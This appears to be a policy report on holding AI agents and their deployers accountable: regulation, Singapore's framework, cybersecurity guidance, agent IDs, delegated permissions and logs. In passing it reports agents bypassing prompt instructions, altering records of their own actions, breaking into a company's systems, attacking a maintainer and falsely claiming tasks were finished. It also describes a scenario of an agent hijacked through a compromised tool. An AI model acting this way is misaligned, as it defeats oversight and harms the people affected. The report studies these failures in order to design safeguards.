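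Suppose a bakery chain uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, although the agent's instructions do not mention recruitment. Once the high-risk rules apply, the chain will count as the developer of a hiring system. It will need technical documentation for software it did not write and may not be able to inspect. The rules place this duty on the chain because it chose the use, even though it may know little about the system.

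The Act partly addresses this by requiring the original developer to cooperate and supply information. But the developer can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any careful developer of a general-purpose agent will include that statement in its terms. A better rule would let developers rely on the statement only if they also took reasonable steps to prevent high-risk uses, for example by making the agent decline to rank applicants.

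An agent can also enter a high-risk field without anybody choosing it. If the bakery's manager asks the agent to clear her inbox and it rejects 20 job applicants along the way, neither she nor the developer had decided to use it for hiring. She arguably changed its purpose by giving it an inbox that contained applications. That seems harsh if she did not know they were there, but otherwise the rejected applicants lose the Act's protection because the agent acted without instructions. Regulators could avoid both results by judging an agent by what its permissions allow it to do. The chain would then have to block it from answering applicants or meet the requirements for hiring systems.

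### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidance specifically for agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions: assess and limit the risks at the start, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly.

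The framework's first dimension begins with deciding whether to use an agent at all. An organisation should consider how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, what data and systems the agent can reach, and how much the agent decides for itself. In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos applies these factors by sorting its internal IT requests into three tiers.

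| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

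Dayos says this arrangement replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos treats everything in the first tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the wrong person is given access, the company can withdraw it after two weeks, but that person will still know what they read. Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on whether the software can undo it.

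Under the second dimension, organisations should set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to be consulted about. It lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, so the wholesaler would at least need a good reason for setting its threshold so high. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA also prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may forget or bypass the instructions, as Alice's agent did.

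The May version adds two ways to check the people who approve an agent's actions: tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a warning sign, but a low rate of overruling may only mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Planting mistakes to see whether the approvers catch them therefore remains the better test.

The framework then divides the work among the people and companies involved.

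| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Leaders of the organisation | Set the agent's goals, permitted uses and limits on data; decide how staff escalate problems |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent; teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards; test the agent by attacking it |
| Users | Follow the policies, attend training and report faults |
| Outside developers, platforms and tool suppliers | Meet the terms on security, performance and data that the organisation has agreed with them |

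Inside an organisation this is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands, because leaders can assign each task and check that it gets done. It works less well between organisations. IMDA advises deployers to clarify each party's obligations in contracts and to ask suppliers how their agents handle data. A small wholesaler can ask, but it usually has to accept the platform's standard terms. The framework also suggests giving the agent less access or using something else if the supplier's answers are inadequate, which is more practical for such a firm.

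### Guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a more cautious position on 1 May 2026, jointly with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all before giving it to an agent.

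In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews this access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done it all.

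The six agencies address their recommendations to developers, vendors and operators, who are roughly this report's deployers. Developers should build in points where a person can interrupt the agent, keep detailed logs by default, and prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. Vendors and operators should give agents little autonomy at first and extend it gradually, and operators' policies should state who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, a restriction that would have stopped OpenAI's agents from altering records of what they had done. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as requiring human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent deletes critical records.

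In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended much of this advice to individuals, telling them to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what the agents do. Alice's agent had her card details, so her use of it would probably not have counted as low-risk.

The agencies' rule of "low-risk tasks only" is easier to remember than Singapore's list of factors, but many organisations already ignore it. According to the opening of the guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The rule is also hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which can use the same email access to book a meeting room or leak a contract. It therefore makes most sense as a limit on what an agent can access, because the assigned task matters less if the agent cannot open the contracts folder.

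None of this guidance is binding, but in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced their risks. If a deployer ignored the advice of six government agencies, a court might well ask why when deciding whether it took reasonable care.

### Do regulated firms answer for an agent's unexpected acts?

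Banks, online platforms and companies that handle personal data already have their own regulators. Reed and colleagues examined whether such a firm, which they call a "user" and this report calls a deployer, can excuse a breach by saying that its agent acted unexpectedly. The answer depends on how the regulator has framed the duty.

Under data protection law, a company that decides how and why to process personal data must achieve compliance with the rules and be able to show it. If the company lets an agent make some of those decisions, it is still responsible for the results, because choosing the agent was itself a decision about processing. Reed and colleagues cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters. They say the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and that the data protection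 regulator rejected this argument.

UK financial regulation also requires firms to achieve results, and senior managers can be personally responsible for them. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, has suggested it would be unlikely to accept an agent's autonomy as a defence, though a 2026 review for the authority left the question to future reform. Online platforms have a weaker duty to take care to find and reduce risks, so a platform that did this properly may not be at fault when an agent does something new.

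In practice, the two kinds of duty differ less than they appear to. Regulators often go easier on firms that followed their guidance, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for a single failure in a well-run firm. Reed and colleagues conclude that the standard in practice is something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but short of an absolute duty. So a regulated firm is generally held responsible for its agent's unexpected actions, but the severity of the penalty depends on what the firm did beforehand.

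This gives banks an incentive to monitor their agents less, so that they can say they did not know about any bias. Close monitoring may uncover evidence of bias that could put a bank in breach of financial, data protection and AI rules at the same time. Regulators could counter this incentive by penalising poor monitoring more heavily than problems that a firm finds, reports and corrects.

Reed and colleagues also think that regulation puts too much of the burden on the firm at the end of the supply chain, which must manage risks it may be unable to see or control. They would keep that firm primarily responsible but regulate its suppliers too. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such firms, funded the research. Regulating suppliers does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

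One proposal for duties of care is to judge an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. This gives courts a familiar standard, but it fits some failures badly. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day with the same error rate as a human clerk would meet the standard, even if all its errors affected customers with foreign names. Twenty clerks making unrelated mistakes would not cause that kind of harm.

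### Who checks the developers?

Most of these duties rely on companies to assess themselves. Even under the AI Act, developers will be able to do their own assessments for most of the listed high-risk uses. Several laws and proposals would add outside checks, at least for developers of the most capable models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees might be lenient. AB 1405, another California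 bill from 2025, addresses part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

Other checks are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

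| Check | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The developer, though the Commission can examine the model itself | The Commission | A fine, or a demand to restrict or withdraw the model |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's financial regulator | The state, and the public through published protocols and reports | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
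| SB 813, early version | A private certifier approved by the state | The certifier, which would report to the state | Loss of the certificate and of the legal defence |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Presumably the company's board | Nothing that the government can enforce |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the company | Whoever the company's agreement with them allows | No legal penalty, but bad publicity if they may publish |

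Bovens's definition favours the European and New York laws, because it treats a developer as accountable only if a check can have consequences. But a regulator that reads documents may learn less than an evaluator who works near the engineers. Evaluators already inside OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the advice to let its hacking test continue, though they could have stopped the test only if their agreement gave them that power. A law could combine the advantages by requiring developers to admit evaluators and letting those evaluators report directly to a regulator.

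### Industry's objections

Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist contract terms on agents because the main risk, unexpected action, is so unpredictable. They also expect confidentiality to limit what suppliers disclose. Suppliers say they cannot promise how an agent will behave, which is partly true, but they can promise to report faults, keep logs and admit auditors without predicting its behaviour. Britain's financial regulator already requires banks to obtain similar commitments from their IT outsourcing suppliers, who responded by offering special terms for financial firms.

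Companies also object to overlapping rules. A European bank that uses AI to score borrowers must answer different questions about the same system under the AI Act, data protection law, equality law and several sets of financial regulation. Reed and colleagues add that meeting the AI Act's detailed requirements can become a box-ticking exercise, with no guarantee that it makes anyone safer. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. If documenting a system costs €100,000, a developer with 5,000 customers can recover that by charging each €20, while one with 50 customers would have to charge each €2,000.

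The Commission has acknowledged part of this problem. PYMNTS quotes it calling the treatment of companies that modify models "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", and the high threshold exempts nearly all of them. Some developers want even less regulation. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

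The feasibility objection is strongest against continuous human supervision, which even IMDA calls impractical at scale. It is much weaker against limits on access, because keeping an agent out of the contracts folder takes little effort and does not require anyone to predict what the agent would have done there.

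## How can an agent's action be traced to an accountable party?

Someone harmed by an AI agent can hold a person or company to account only if they can find out whose agent it was. The maintainer attacked by an OpenClaw agent could not identify its operator, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward.

A smaller, invented case shows what a victim needs to know. Marta asks her AI assistant to arrange a night in Lyon and lets it spend up to €200 until midnight. The assistant buys a train ticket and passes the hotel booking to a second agent run by another company. The second agent books a room at a small hotel and also holds three more, free of charge, in case Marta prefers one of them. It releases them at 21:50, too late for the hotel to fill them. At €96 a room, the hotel loses €288.

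The hotel's owner wants to know which agent did this, for whom, and with what permission. She may have only an IP address, but an IP address can change, and several users can share one.

### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea by proposing an ID for each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would combine a unique string, like an aircraft's tail number, with information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

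The links between agents matter when one agent divides up a task. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates many sub-agents that make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might manage this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but it could take longer.

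An ID is useful only if nobody can fake it. An attacker might alter a genuine ID on its way to the hotel, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures help against the first two. The third requires a way to tie the ID to the messages the agent sends.

The ID must also lead to someone who can answer for the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this "identity binding" and compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. An ID could also include certificates, such as an auditor's statement about which tools the agent can use, but their reliability depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without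 checking them. They cite research that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Delegation from a person to an agent

The hotel also needs evidence that somebody authorised the booking. Many websites use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their account without revealing their password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one app to one service. Marta's permission passes twice, and she might not be present the second time. Developers who use OAuth for agents without changing it tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token, so that the service cannot tell the agent from the user, or to give the agent a permanent key with too much access.

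"On-behalf-of" tokens avoid this by putting the user's identity and the agent's in separate fields. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes using three tokens. The first comes from the user's login service and identifies the user. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises the agent and refers to the other two, for example through a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed them. A website that trusts the login service can check all three before letting the agent in.

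*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, adds rules for longer delegation chains. A service must check the whole chain, and no agent may pass on more permission than it has.

The hotel can use such records only if its software can read them, so the companies involved need common standards. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to encourage such standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the aim as agents that work securely for their users and smoothly with each other. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

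A NIST concept paper also proposes a project on tracing actions to the agent that took them and then to the human who delegated the permission. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth. Websites already use these standards, which should make adoption easier, but the adapted versions will have to handle more than one step of delegation.

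### The records in Marta's case

If all the companies involved kept such records, Marta's evening might look like this. A-17 is her assistant and B-52 is the booking agent.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Marta approves the task | Permission 1: A-17 may buy a train ticket and one hotel room, for up to €200 in total, until midnight. Signed by Marta |
| 18:10 | A-17 buys the ticket | A-17 paid the railway €84 under permission 1; €116 remains |
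| 18:15 | A-17 passes on the hotel booking | Permission 2, based on permission 1: B-52, run by a named booking company, may book one room for up to €110 until 22:00. Signed by A-17 |
| 18:20 | B-52 books one room and holds three | B-52 booked room 4 for €96 and held rooms 5, 6 and 7 under permission 2 |
| 21:50 | B-52 releases the extra rooms | B-52 released rooms 5, 6 and 7 |

The hotel's owner can follow these records from the three rooms to B-52, then to A-17 and Marta. The owner can also see that B-52 had permission for only one room, which suggests that B-52's company is more responsible than Marta. Each field records different information, so where the tracing stops depends on which field is missing.

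| Field | Question it answers | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| B-52's identifier | Which agent held the rooms? | The owner cannot tell B-52 from the company's other agents |
| The booking company's name | Who runs the agent and can stop it? | She has a code but nobody to contact |
| The link to permission 1 | For whom was B-52 acting? | The trail ends at the booking company |
| "One room" | What could B-52 do? | Nobody can tell whether B-52 went too far or A-17 gave it careless instructions |
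| Spending limit and end time | Did the permission cover this price at this time? | The company could rely on an expired permission or one for a smaller sum |
| Signatures | Did Marta and A-17 really give permission? | Marta could deny it, or an impostor could have invented it |
| The logged action | What did B-52 do? | The owner can prove that B-52 had permission to book, but not that it held the extra rooms |

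Complete records would make the problem of many hands easier, but they would not determine how much of the €288 each party should pay. The booking company could argue that the hotel's software should have read "one room" and refused the extra holds.

### Limits on permissions

The €110 limit protected Marta's money, but it did not prevent the hotel's loss, because holding rooms was free. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly argues that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel another person's meeting. A permission should therefore specify which actions affecting other people the agent may take.

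A spending limit also requires somebody to keep a running total. Suppose B-52 shows permission 2 to two hotels at once and books a €96 room at each. Each hotel sees a valid permission for up to €110, but the total is €192. Marta's bank could prevent this by issuing a temporary card number that allows only €110 in total payments.

Inside companies, agents often have too much access from the start. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and reported that agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, warned that if a colleague who can see patients' health information creates an agent and shares it, people without that access can get the information through the agent. A rule against granting more permission than one has would not prevent this, because the colleague did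 have access. A log that recorded only the creator's name would also identify the wrong person.

### Logs and explanations

Elsayed and Jones's interviewees often preferred "decision traces" to ordinary logs of inputs and outputs. A trace also includes the agent's written reasoning and its use of tools. In a separate survey of 370 executives, 76.1 per cent rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. (Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.)

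A trace may still not explain what happened, because an agent's written reasoning can be unreliable. Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. In several *Agents of Chaos* cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. The hotel's booking system is better evidence of what B-52 did, because B-52 could not edit it.

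It is also hard to know in advance what to record. Cranefield and Oren suggest recording, for each decision, the relevant facts, the options considered, the reasons for the choice and the result. They acknowledge that the agent and the person who later questions it may disagree about what was relevant. Recording everything would avoid this disagreement but could expose the private information of everyone the agent dealt with.

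### Revocation

Suppose Marta cancels the trip at 19:00 and withdraws permission 1. That should also end permission 2, which depends on it. But permission 2 still has a valid signature and an end time of 22:00, so a hotel that checks only those will accept it. The hotel has to ask whoever issued the permission whether it still applies.

Permissions that expire quickly reduce the danger. If permission 2 had to be renewed every ten minutes, B-52 could use it for at most ten minutes after Marta changed her mind. *OpenID Connect for Agents* recommends time limits and treats a reliable way to revoke permissions as essential.

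Strangers may need to stop an agent too. In another scenario from their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and spams online forums. One forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can move on to the next. If every forum sees the same ID, they can all report it to the deployer, which can shut the agent down, though the deployer may not respond. Their 2025 paper adds that websites could give agents a separate entrance and close it in an emergency while people kept using the ordinary one.

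### The reduced-supervision paradox

Marta's assistant was useful because she did not have to watch it. An agent becomes more valuable as people inspect fewer of its steps, but accountability then depends more on the infrastructure that replaces their inspection. Shi and DiFranzo call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". Besides permissions and logs, the infrastructure includes checkpoints before important actions, independent checks of the result, and ways for people to repair mistakes and challenge what the agent did.

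Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and guidance. While 37 documents clearly included monitoring or action records, only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 an independent check, 2 a way to repair the effects, and 1 a way to challenge the action. The document that described a way to challenge the action was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

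These numbers do not show how many agents lack such features. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and they report no independent check of their coding. Researchers writing about how agents edit software also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the pattern was much the same in the 17 other documents, of which 9 clearly described records of actions and none clearly described a way to repair the effects.

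Better logs may therefore help the company that runs an agent without helping the people the agent harms. Shi and DiFranzo would give each consequential action a reference number that anyone affected could use to complain. Each of B-52's holds could have come with such a number, the permission B-52 claimed and the booking company's address. This would take little effort, and the hotel's owner would not need to see Marta's instructions or the rest of the log.

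### Agents that give and demand accounts

The owner learned of the problem at 21:50, too late to fill the rooms. Another agent might have noticed earlier. Cranefield and Oren want agents that can explain their own conduct and ask other agents to explain theirs. At 18:21, A-17 could have asked B-52 why it had held extra rooms and told it to release them.

In their own example, a robot delivers supplies hours late after a fictional earthquake, and wounded people get worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial map, which would have shown the obstacle in its way. Its rules allowed a request only if its current map was at least a day old, and that map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates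 and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

The inquiries in this example lead to better rules, and a human has to answer for a bad decision. But the robots follow explicit rules and describe them truthfully, and we can't assume that agents built on language models would do the same. B-52 might give a false explanation, and A-17 might accept it, especially if both ran on the same model. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a tested system. One open question is when an inquiry is worthwhile. It probably isn't if a taxi that should take at most 30 minutes arrives after 31, unless the passenger has missed an expensive flight.

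Whatever the agents tell each other, a company or person still has to pay the hotel.

### The cost to privacy

The hotel's owner can complain without knowing Marta's name. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold her name and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. The hotel might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

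This protects Marta only as long as the intermediary keeps her identity secret. Criminals could steal its records, and governments could demand them. Even without her name, companies could use her agent's ID to follow its activities across websites, as they do with cookies, and work out a lot about her. A new ID for each task would make this tracking harder, but it would also make it harder to link incidents involving the same agent. Chan and colleagues also warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

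For reasons like these, the 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments. It argues that IDs are most justified when agents make large payments or contact people, and that agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

### Agents that stay anonymous

Someone who runs an agent privately on an open-weight model has no deployer to issue an ID or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest making IDs easy to obtain, as the service Let's Encrypt did for websites' security certificates. This would help honest users, but others would have little reason to apply.

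Payment and telephone companies could restrict agents without an ID, and Senator Warner's proposed register would put similar pressure on agents that use large platforms. But a service first has to recognise that its visitor is an agent. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person, and the puzzles that websites use to tell them apart are unreliable.

An agent that breaks into a computer is even less likely to present a genuine ID. Hugging Face would still have had to rely on traces in its own systems and on OpenAI's willingness to search its logs. An attacker could also use a stolen ID to frame an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

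The hotel can also protect itself without knowing who is behind a booking. Suppose it charged a €20 deposit for each room on hold and kept the deposit if the guest released the room after 18:00. One room and three holds would have cost B-52 €156, more than its €110 limit, so a card with that limit would have blocked the extra holds. An anonymous agent with more money could still have held the rooms, but the hotel would have kept €60.
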